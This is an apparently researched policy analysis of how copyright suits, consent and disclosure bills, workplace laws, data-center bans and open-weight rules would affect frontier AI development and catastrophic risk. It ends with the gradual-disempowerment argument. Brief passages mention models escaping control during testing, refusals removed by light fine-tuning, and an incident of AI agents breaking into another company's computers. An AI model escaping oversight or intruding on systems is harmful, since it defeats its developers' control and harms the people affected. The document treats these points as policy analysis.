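Construction unions would probably support liability for damages more readily than an order to stop development. Companies that slow down voluntarily also face legal risk. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit filed in September that accuses four developers of coordinating to slow AI development at their paying subscribers' expense.

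## Would copyright, consent and workplace rules slow frontier AI?

In 2022, Matthew Barnett was responding to friends who thought that anything that slowed AI would gain time for safety. Creators and unions have since won a settlement, a court ruling and several laws, so there is now some evidence of how much time such victories gain.

The answer depends on whether the rules slow development, meaning the making of new and more capable models, or deployment, meaning the use of models, for example by a studio that stops hiring illustrators. Unions and creators mostly suffer from deployment, while catastrophic-risk advocates worry at least as much about development, because a model could escape control while its developer is still testing it. A rule on deployment slows development mainly by reducing what customers pay, which leaves the developer less to spend on its next model.

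### How much delay a lost dollar buys

If a developer's spending triples every year and a new rule permanently takes away a share *s* of it, the developer will reach each level of spending later than it otherwise would. The delay in years is ln(1/(1 − *s*)) divided by ln 3.

| Share of spending lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 8 days |
| 10 percent | 5 weeks |
| One third | 4½ months |
| Half | 7½ months |

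The tripling is an assumption, and if spending only doubled each year, the delays would be about 1.6 times as long. The delays don't accumulate, so a developer that loses 10 percent every year stays five weeks behind. Investors might replace the lost money, or they might withdraw much more than the rule cost out of fear. Progress also depends on more than spending, since better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same chips. Still, the table shows why a rule has to be very expensive before it delays development much.

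### Opt-in, opt-out and disclosure

Under an opt-in rule, a developer needs permission before it trains on a work, so it can't use a novelist's books if she never replies to its request. Under an opt-out rule, it may use her books until she objects. A disclosure rule gives her no say over training, but lets her find out whether the developer used her books.

Opt-in would restrict training the most. But AB 412 and the TRAIN Act, two bills with union backing, require only disclosure.

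SAG-AFTRA sponsored California's AB 412 with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), describes the version that senators considered in June 2026. An artist could ask a developer whether it had trained a model on her registered works, and the developer would have 30 days to check and reply. If it didn't, she could sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and each further day without a reply would count as a new violation. A developer that ignored 1,000 artists for 100 days could owe $100 million. However, the bill's author agreed to give developers another 30 days to correct a violation before an artist could sue.

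A 2024 California law already makes developers publish a summary of their training data, but an illustrator can't tell from a summary whether the data includes her pictures. The California Senate Judiciary Committee points out that she can currently find out only by suing, which many artists can't afford.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill, arguing that it would make developers check huge amounts of online material against a copyright system not designed for this, and that it would affect far more than the big AI companies. In a letter to senators, Alajaji (2026) of EFF added that copyright owners can already enforce their rights in federal court. According to CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026), a committee held the bill on August 13, which normally kills a bill for the session.

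In January 2026, Representatives Madeleine Dean (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced a House version of the TRAIN Act, the federal bill on subpoenas for training records, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed no further progress by May.

Neither bill would remove any books from training sets. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 412, told legislators that it "does not say whether or how models can be trained", according to CalMatters. The bills would therefore probably have little direct effect on catastrophic risk. But disclosure would help creators find evidence for lawsuits, which could have a larger effect.

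### What the courts have decided

Copyright owners had brought more than 70 suits against AI companies by the end of 2025, according to Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. Most depend on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

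In 2025, two California judges ruled on the use of books to train language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But the judge did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million copies from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would hurt sales of their own. He expected authors with better evidence to win often.

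Chhabria added that training for nonprofit purposes, such as medical research or national security, might be fair use even if it did some harm to the market. This partly answers Barnett's worry that data limits would hamper alignment research, since a nonprofit laboratory might be free to train on books that a company had to license. Safety advocates may be less pleased that a military laboratory might be free to do the same.

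Creators did better in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up that has since closed, trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries that editors at the research service Westlaw write for court opinions. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. The court found the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed the case was not about generative AI. Ross has asked the full court to rehear it.

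In the biggest case, Judge Sidney Stein in New York is about to consider whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outsiders. SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds support the authors and publishers, while EFF and the American Library Association support the companies. So does the US Justice Department, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

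### What the Anthropic settlement cost

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that this is four times the legal minimum of $750 per work. The legal maximum is $150,000 per work, so Anthropic in theory risked a verdict of about $72 billion at trial. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for more than 91 percent of the works, whereas fewer than 10 percent of eligible people typically file claims in a class action.

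The $1.5 billion payment would have covered the cost of training GPT-4 about 24 times over, based on a leaked estimate of $63 million, but budgets have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in September 2025, the month the two sides filed their settlement, so the payment equals less than an eighth of one funding round. If a developer spends $20 billion a year (an invented figure), a single payment of that size would delay it by less than four weeks, and it could catch up the following year.

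The settlement also did not affect Claude. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but according to the Authors Guild, it has told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. The *Bartz* ruling suggests a much cheaper method for other developers, which is to buy and scan used books. If that costs $20 per book, all 482,460 works would cost less than $10 million. The settlement therefore makes piracy expensive but adds little to the cost of training, so its effect on catastrophic risk is probably small.

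The New York case could cost far more. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. At $3,000 each, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe about $32 billion, and even at the $750 minimum they would owe about $8 billion. A court might not count or value the works this way, particularly if many are short news articles. In its original complaint, the New York Times also asked the court to have models trained on its articles destroyed. Such an order could set a developer back many months, because it would have to train replacements on data it had permission to use. No court has yet ordered a frontier developer to destroy a model, and a judge might well prefer to award money.

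### Whom licensing would slow

If courts required licenses, some developers might be unable to get them at a reasonable price. Meta tried to negotiate with several publishers before it turned to pirate libraries, and found licensing harder than it had expected. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that licensing at internet scale is impossible. The talent agency CAA, in a brief joined by Cate Blanchett and Steven Soderbergh, replies that licenses for AI training are workable. Both may be right, since a company can sign a contract with Disney or a large publisher but can hardly negotiate with everyone who has posted on a forum.

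A fixed license fee is also harder on small companies. Say a basic collection of licensed books, news and pictures costs $500 million a year. A developer with a $20 billion budget would spend 2.5 percent of it on the license and fall eight days behind. A start-up with $100 million couldn't enter the market. The companies that opposed AB 412 similarly argued that its paperwork would hurt smaller firms most. They had their own reasons to object, but fixed costs usually do affect small firms more.

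A rightsholder can also refuse to license its work to a rival. Ross asked Westlaw for a license before using the headnotes, and Westlaw refused. A leading AI company could similarly keep rivals from licensing a publisher's work by paying for exclusive rights.

So licensing would probably slow the leading AI companies very little while protecting them from new competitors. Safety advocates could see some benefit in that, because a few companies are easier to inspect than dozens, and a leader with no close rival may feel less pressure to rush. But licensing would also concentrate power in the companies that campaigners such as Alex McCoy most want to restrain, and publishers who earn a steady income from those companies would have less reason to help.

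### Data that needs no license

Developers can rely less on other people's work by using synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for instance when a program it wrote passes a test.

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using the second method to train a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without worked examples of how to reason. During training, the model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. This kind of training requires problems with checkable answers, but very few creative works such as novels or paintings.

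But R1-Zero was built on a model that DeepSeek had already trained on trillions of words that people wrote. An opt-in rule passed now would therefore restrict newcomers more than developers that kept their existing models, because those developers could use them to write new training data and then improve the next model through practice. The rule would have a larger effect if it also covered models trained on unlicensed work, or data that those models produced, but courts haven't settled whether copyright reaches that far.

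The two methods also help most with the abilities that worry safety advocates. A program can check whether an attempted hack worked, but not whether an illustration is good. Strict consent rules might therefore slow image and music generators considerably, which would benefit illustrators, but have much less effect on a model that writes code and breaks into computers.

The effect of opt-in consent on catastrophic risk is unknown. It would probably be small if developers could keep their existing models, but could be large if they had to start again. An opt-out rule would have less effect, since most owners of obscure works would never get round to objecting.

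### Workplace rules

California's unions finally got much of what they wanted from Governor Newsom in September 2026. He signed SB 947, a successor to the bill on "robot bosses" that he had vetoed a year earlier, along with several other measures that California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed:

| Law | What it does | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data | AI recommendations that a manager checks |
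| SB 951 | Gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI, and orders a state study | The layoffs |
| AB 1883 | Bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects their neural data | Most other monitoring |
| AB 1979 | Keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals | AI advice to those professionals |
| SB 928 | Forbids replacing California State University faculty with AI | AI as a teaching aid |
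| AB 2148 | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people | AI tools that they use |
| AB 1609 | Requires businesses to provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request | Chatbots that answer first |

None of these laws limits what a developer may train, though they might reduce its sales a little. AB 1609 could matter most, because customer service is an obvious use for chatbots and every business that uses one would still have to pay some people. But even if all seven laws together cost a frontier developer 2.5 percent of its budget, which seems far too high an estimate for one state, it would fall eight days behind.

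Slower deployment could even help development for a while. If developers need fewer chips to serve customers, they can use more for research, provided they can still afford the chips.

The laws also don't restrict AI companies' internal use of AI to write code and run experiments for the next model, which worries many safety advocates. SB 951 might require a developer to tell its engineers more about why it was laying them off, but it wouldn't stop the developer from giving their work to AI. These laws likely have little effect on catastrophic risk, but that doesn't make them less useful to warehouse workers or nurses.

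The Teamsters' bill on driverless trucks, which Newsom vetoed twice according to Mills Rodrigo, would have restricted deployment more severely, because paying a driver to stay aboard removes most of the savings from automation. But a truck's driving system isn't a frontier model, and most of the companies that make these systems aren't trying to build superintelligence, so the bill would probably have had almost no effect on catastrophic risk.

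Newsom seems more willing to sign laws that let private employers keep using their software than laws that make it pointless. The two laws that reserve whole jobs for people, SB 928 and AB 2148, protect teachers in public institutions. If that pattern holds, the workplace rules most likely to pass would slow AI the least.

### Data center moratoriums

A ban on new data centers is different because it restricts something developers need for both training and deployment. Its effect depends mainly on how much territory it covers. Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay frontier AI by only hours is plausible, since a company can usually build somewhere else. State and local bans will probably have little effect on catastrophic risk unless many states adopt them together.

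The national bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be much harder to avoid, but developers could delay its effects. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for research and training. Moving a third of the chips that serve customers to research would increase its research capacity by half without a new building. If the company normally triples that capacity every year, this would cover about four and a half months of growth. A ban might therefore affect customers before it affected research. The company could also put newer chips in old buildings, or finish sites already under construction if the law allowed it.

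After that, growth would slow unless the company built abroad, which would require a friendly country with enough electricity and US permission to export the chips. Foreign competitors would continue, and algorithms would keep improving. Some of Anthropic's frontier models have already needed less computing power than outsiders assumed. A national moratorium could still affect frontier development more than any current copyright or workplace rule. No one knows whether the effect would be large enough to matter, and whether it would make a catastrophe less likely or just move the research elsewhere.

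Support for restricting construction is narrow. Leaders of the nurses', flight attendants' and office workers' unions favor it, but the AFL-CIO has not backed a moratorium. People who worry about advanced AI are also divided, with Sanders and Andy Masley on opposite sides.

The building trades have a good reason to object besides the number of jobs at stake. Their members would lose work as soon as the ban began and would bear most of the early losses. Any gain in safety, which nobody can yet estimate, would come months or years later, once developers had run out of ways to use their existing buildings. Job guarantees or public construction projects might persuade some members, but a safety group can't offer either without a legislature's help.

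## Open-weight models as a point of conflict

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, so many catastrophic-risk advocates want limits on releasing the weights of the most capable models. Some artists, however, want more open models because they don't want to depend on a few large companies.

### Why release worries safety advocates

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close suspicious accounts. If the company finds a serious flaw, it can withdraw the model the same day.

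Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, and the developer can't see their prompts. They can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. This takes little data. A California Assembly committee noted in June 2024 that, according to OpenAI, the behavior of the company's models begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

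Open release also has benefits for safety. The committee pointed out that independent experts can't examine the inner workings of closed models. NTIA (2024), the US telecommunications agency, wrote that open weights may speed up safety research and give small companies and nonprofits access to AI. It later found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks, according to Public Knowledge, a digital rights group. But that 2024 finding predates the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. If a similar model were running on thousands of strangers' machines, OpenAI couldn't shut it down as it could its own agents.

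### Artists on both sides

Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films, sued the makers of two image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Midjourney keeps its weights private, while Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion's in 2022. Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, told senators that it is nearly impossible to make a model forget an artist's work without destroying the model and starting again. She was talking about generative AI in general. Open release makes the problem worse, because a court can order Stability AI to destroy its own copy but can hardly find everyone else's.

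She also described how widely people use such tools to imitate artists. By December 2022, users had used the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name in prompts about 400,000 times on Midjourney, Stability AI's software and a pornography generator called Unstable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's license forbade illegal uses, but Stability AI couldn't monitor how people used their copies.

Performers have a similar problem with voices. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator told senators that without a federal right to their voices and likenesses, members "cannot control what others do" with digital replicas of them (Crabtree-Ireland, 2024). The union can negotiate with companies that want its cooperation. For example, Ethovox, which voice actors own, agreed to SAG-AFTRA's rules on consent, pay and control for a voice model it was building. But the union has no contract with someone who downloads a free voice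 model, and if the model's developer has shut down or is abroad, an actor may have no company to sue.

Other artists see closed models as the greater problem. On November 26, 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, gave the public access to it before its release (Fortune, 2024). They accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning that it was using them to make Sora look friendly to artists. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reproduces their letter. About 300 artists had received access. They tested Sora without pay, apart from a few who would win a competition, and needed OpenAI's approval to share each video.

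The protesters weren't against AI. They recommended four open-source video tools, including CogVideoX and Mochi 1, and encouraged artists to train models on their own datasets. They admitted that many artists lack the hardware or skills to do this.

Jake Elwes, one of the organizers, also complained that OpenAI's program was "safety taped". OpenAI ended the public's access after three hours, by which time users had made 217 videos. It could do so only because Sora ran on its servers. A safety advocate would want a company to be able to cut off access to a dangerous model, while the protesters wanted tools that no company could take away.

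### Open data is a different demand

Creators often call for openness when they mean openness about training data. At a press conference for AB 412, the California disclosure bill, SAG-AFTRA secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher objected to companies that harvest creative work "in the dark". A developer could comply with that bill and keep its weights secret, or publish its weights and keep its data secret:

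| Model | Can anyone download the weights? | Can artists check the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Yes | Largely, because it used a public dataset |
| Llama 3 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | No | No |
| Adobe Firefly | No | No, only broad categories |

Ortiz testified that she found almost all her fine art in LAION, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. She could check because LAION's makers had published it, whereas she couldn't check Adobe's training data in the same way. The open data gave her evidence, but Stable Diffusion's weights were also open, so the model could not be recalled.

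Groups that agree with creators about disclosing training data may still oppose them on requiring consent to use it. Creative Commons and Communia (2023), two organizations that promote sharing of creative work, supported more transparency about training data in Europe. They also wanted to keep the exceptions in European copyright law that let developers train on works without asking each owner first.

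No major American union appears to have taken a public position on open weights. The AFL-CIO's principles call for consent for training and legal liability but don't mention them. The American Federation of Musicians launched a campaign in October 2026 for consent, credit and compensation, according to The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026). It wants musicians to have the right to reject AI uses of their performances, even when a record label owns the recording and wants to license it. If the federation wins that right, members could refuse any license that lets an AI company publish a model's weights. They might do so because it would be hard to collect royalties from people running their own copies of the model.

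### Open-source developers against SB 1047

SB 1047 did not ban open release, but legislators had to decide how long a developer would remain responsible for a model that other people could change. In the version the California Assembly committee considered in June 2024, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest model the bill covered. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much extra training by others, when a few dozen examples can change a model's behavior.

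Open-source developers also worried about having to be able to shut a model down, since they can't shut down other people's copies. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said this duty would apply only to models in the developer's possession, as Transformer reported. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an amendment that limited the duty to computers in the developer's "custody, control, or possession". The committee assured open-source users that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The limit made the bill workable for open-source developers, but the shutdown duty would not cover copies of a dangerous model that had already spread.

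On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they supported responsible AI development but that the bill needed changes so it would not "harm the open-source community". Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that publishes its models, and Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing weights. A week later, Wiener announced amendments. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors:

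- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower that figure.
- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" against disasters, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- A developer would be liable only if its model caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 on removing an open model's refusals and then uses it to shut down a power grid. He would have no duties as a developer under the bill, though he would be guilty of other crimes. A court would ask whether the original developer had taken reasonable care and whether the model had meaningfully helped the attacker. If another equally capable model was already free to download, the developer might argue that its own release had made no difference.

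The amendments didn't satisfy the critics. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do to open source and to look for alternatives. *SB 1047 is Amended*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that liability would make open-source AI "challenging, if not impossible, at the frontier". Its writer thought many of the bill's supporters saw open-source AI as close to an existential threat, and wished they were more open about where the bill was heading.

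That criticism has some merit. A company that keeps its weights private can fix a mistake after release, so reasonable care would presumably require more testing from a company that publishes them. If a model were dangerous enough, reasonable care would mean not publishing the weights at all. But this is because published weights can't be recalled, and it would be true under ordinary negligence law too.

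A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats raised a different objection, that the bill could entrench large AI companies by making it harder for small ones to compete. As with copyright licensing, that would trouble campaigners who want to weaken the large companies. SAG-AFTRA backed the bill after the August amendments, so it was on the opposite side from Mozilla, though there is no sign that open weights influenced its decision.

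### How later laws treat open release

SB 53 treats open release as a form of deployment because its definition of "deploy" includes letting others modify or copy a frontier model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A large developer that publishes its weights must therefore publish a summary of its risk assessments, just as it would for a closed model. The law doesn't require the developer to be able to shut the model down. An earlier version would have required developers to disclose whether they could, according to the committee's analysis of that version.

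SB 53 also requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but it allows the developer to publish the same weights after filing the required report. Theft and publication would expose the public to much the same danger, except that a developer who publishes has had the chance to test the model first.

The European Union's AI Act separates the issues of openness, safety and copyright fairly well. It exempts developers of open models from certain documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. ECS (2025), a society of European copyright scholars, argued that the key role of open source in AI should guide how this exemption is interpreted. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, which gives creators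 information whether or not the model is exempt.

### Chinese models and the limits of local rules

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observed in February that the most discussed open-weight models now all come from China, whereas earlier ones were almost always Meta's Llamas. A California rule against releasing weights might stop Meta, but Californians could still download Chinese models.

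The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap may be larger in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, put it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for public ones, deliberately or not.

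The delay between closed and open models gives governments some warning. If a closed model proves good at helping people make a virus, hospitals and DNA suppliers may have four to ten months to prepare before an open model can do the same. But they can use that time only if the developer tests for the ability and tells them, which is a practical argument for disclosure laws like SB 53.

Compute thresholds may not cover open models at all. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold. Models newer than V3, which was released in 2024, may have used more, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires. Safety advocates who want to limit the release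 of dangerous weights worldwide will probably need an agreement that includes China.

### An openly released voice model

Most voice cloning doesn't involve frontier models. In a hypothetical case, a start-up with five employees trains a text-to-speech model using 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of SB 53's threshold, and publishes the weights and code. The software clones a voice only after the speaker has read a random sentence into a microphone to prove consent. Within two days, a programmer publishes a version without this check. By the end of the month, people have downloaded 20,000 copies, and one user is selling audiobooks in a well-known narrator's voice.

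A training consent rule wouldn't have prevented this. It might have earned the narrator a fee if her recordings were in the training data, but many voice models can copy a voice they were never trained on from a few seconds of audio that the user supplies after training.

She could sue the seller if she can find him. In the earlier example of voice cloning, a $2,000 license was cheaper than cloning without permission because one cloned actor in ten won $25,000. If people who run the model at home are so hard to trace that only one victim in fifty wins, cloning without permission costs $500 on average. The license would be cheaper again only if courts awarded more than $100,000.

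Suing the start-up would be harder. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which SAG-AFTRA supported, extends liability to those who distribute tools made mainly for copying people's voices without permission. A general reading program with a consent check probably isn't such a tool, though the version without the check might be. The start-up may also have too little money to pay her.

Her best chance is to get the websites to act. The site that hosts the altered model can remove it, which would stop new downloads there but leave the 20,000 existing copies. The audiobook store can remove the fake recordings, which matters more because the seller needs customers. Neither step requires a ban on open voice models, so artists who agree with Elwes could keep their tools.

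### Could the groups settle this?

Much of the conflict comes from treating all open models alike. Safety advocates are mainly worried about the most capable general models, performers about small cloning tools, and the Sora protesters about having video software of their own. Different rules could deal with each:

| Rule | Effect on voice cloning | Effect on catastrophic risk | Cost to artists who use open tools |
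|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before anyone releases the weights of a highly capable model | Almost none | Potentially large, because it comes before the irreversible step | Almost none today |
| Opt-in consent for training | Pays some performers, but doesn't stop cloning from samples | Probably small | They lose models trained without permission |
| Duty on websites to remove cloning tools and unauthorized replicas | Useful, though old copies remain | Almost none | Small if the rule covers only tools made for unauthorized copying |

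A safety group could support the duty on websites and ask performers to support testing, and neither side would have to give anything up. The testing rule should depend on what a model can do as well as on computing power, or it will miss efficient models. It could explicitly exempt small video and music tools, which would address most of the artists' fears.

Opt-in consent is harder to settle. Ortiz wants it for every model, while Creative Commons and Communia want to keep exceptions that allow training without it. An open-source developer with no budget can't pay thousands of illustrators, so a strict opt-in rule might leave artists to choose between the large companies' tools and models trained on their own work. The Sora protesters recommended that artists train their own models, but few have enough work to train a good video model from scratch.

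The conflict over frontier models is deeper. If a test shows that a model could help someone cause a pandemic, most safety advocates would want its weights kept private indefinitely. That would leave one company in control of the model, which many supporters of open source and critics of Big Tech fear. Public oversight of the company, or a publicly owned model that outside researchers could study under supervision, might make this more acceptable. A temporary delay would be an easier compromise, but if only American developers had to wait six months before publishing weights, people who wanted an open model would have even more reason to use a Chinese one.

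## From job loss to loss of human control: the bridging argument

A safety group might back a rule on voice cloning in return for a union's help with model testing. Some researchers think the two groups have a closer connection than such a trade, because people losing their jobs to AI could be an early stage of a process in which humanity later loses control of its future.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little as AI takes over people's roles, without any AI system seizing power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) makes the related argument that governments and companies would lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people.

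### The argument step by step

Put together, the two works argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them in two ways. They vote, boycott and strike on purpose, and they also matter because hardly anything runs without their work.
3. AI may become able to do nearly all of that work, including any new kinds of work that appear.
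4. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it. An employer also owes minimum wages and payroll taxes for a person, and little of that kind for an AI system.
5. Once institutions can do without people's work, they have less reason to pay, educate or listen to them.
6. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that protect them.
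7. People could end up unable to win their influence back, and eventually unable to meet their basic needs.

The influence people have because institutions need their work is less familiar than voting, partly because nobody has lived in a society without it. For example, a dictator who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and some may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd. Using drones would remove that risk. Drago and Laine give an older example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot riders could dominate a battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth then spread more widely.

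The argument also applies to culture. Until now, an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems make and spread most songs, films and news, such an ideology could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues think human artists might keep niche markets or direct AI-made work, and might increasingly make things to suit the AI systems that choose what people see.

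This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so the argument may appeal to people who find talk of rogue AI far-fetched. Joseph Gordon-Levitt's fear of a few "kings" who own everything is similar to this argument.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable and perhaps get richer while they decide less and less, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy. People who still had votes and property would presumably resist before they went hungry. Kulveit and colleagues answer that by then a state with advanced AI might be able to predict and suppress protests. That is possible, but the severe outcome then depends on the state having already stopped serving its citizens.

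### Losing the power to strike

Unions have the most direct interest in the claim about strikes. Kulveit and colleagues say only briefly that human labor and unions lose leverage when employers have AI alternatives, but the claim is easy to quantify.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a studio loses $5 million for every day its writers are on strike, and that the contract they want would cost it $200 million. After 40 days, holding out has cost the studio as much as settling would have. If AI lets the studio keep 80 percent of its work going, it loses $1 million a day and can hold out for 200 days before its losses match the cost of the contract. The 2023 writers' strike took about 145 days to produce a tentative deal, and by then many writers had gone months without pay.

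In this example the studio hasn't replaced anyone permanently. A union can therefore lose much of its bargaining power before its members lose their jobs. That should worry performers and writers, because their AI protections are in contracts that expire, and they have to win those protections again at each renewal.

Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring junior staff and then lay people off level by level, from the bottom up. A union would find the hiring freeze hard to fight because it would have no dismissed member to defend, even as its membership shrank every year.

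The electricians who build data centers, by contrast, have gained leverage for now. AI companies need them urgently, so a strike would hurt those companies more than it would have a few years ago. Drago and Laine think manual workers may keep some value while AI is confined to computers, and lose it as robots improve. If Drago and Laine are right, the building trades will be among the last to lose their leverage, so their unions have little reason to worry about losing it today.

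### How much the US government depends on taxing work

A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, for example by paying for schools. Drago and Laine compare a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil and can neglect its people and still fund itself. A government funded by AI companies might neglect its people too.

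The United States is a long way from that. Federal receipts reached a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Individual income taxes brought in 52.7 percent, social insurance taxes 33.5 percent and corporate income taxes 7.1 percent, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

Income and social insurance taxes together make up 86 percent, but that overstates taxes on work because people also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Brookings, using 2023 data, put labor's share of federal tax revenue at about three quarters. As a check, withheld taxes, mostly from paychecks, made up 67 percent of receipts from October 2025 through April 2026, according to figures in CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

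The table below applies the three-quarters estimate to the 2026 total. In the first row, workers receive 60 percent of GDP, roughly the share Kulveit and colleagues say they have received for over a century. Each later row moves income from workers to owners of capital, while the size of the economy and all tax rates stay the same. "Other" covers customs duties and smaller receipts.

| Workers' share of GDP | Taxes on work | Taxes on capital | Other | Total | Share of revenue from work |
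|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | $4.05 trillion | $0.99 trillion | $0.36 trillion | $5.40 trillion | 75 percent |
| 50 percent | $3.38 trillion | $1.23 trillion | $0.36 trillion | $4.97 trillion | 68 percent |
| 30 percent | $2.03 trillion | $1.73 trillion | $0.36 trillion | $4.12 trillion | 49 percent |
| 10 percent | $0.68 trillion | $2.22 trillion | $0.36 trillion | $3.26 trillion | 21 percent |

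If workers' share of GDP fell by 10 percentage points, to 50 percent, taxes on work would fall by a sixth, or about $675 billion. Taxes on capital would rise by a quarter, or about $250 billion. The government would lose a net of roughly $430 billion a year, or 8 percent of its revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the same effect, in which the deficit grows when automation lowers labor's share, because governments tax labor at a higher rate than capital.

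Economic growth could make up the lost revenue. With workers' share of income at 50 percent, an economy about 9 percent larger would bring revenue back to $5.40 trillion. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, though a shift toward capital income would reduce the gain.

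For the bridging argument, the last column matters more than the total. Even if workers' share fell by 10 points, a very large drop by historical standards, the government would still get two thirds of its revenue from people's work, so it would have every reason to care whether they had jobs. Workers' share would have to fall to around 30 percent before work supplied less than half of revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' revenues look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30 percent from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 percent.

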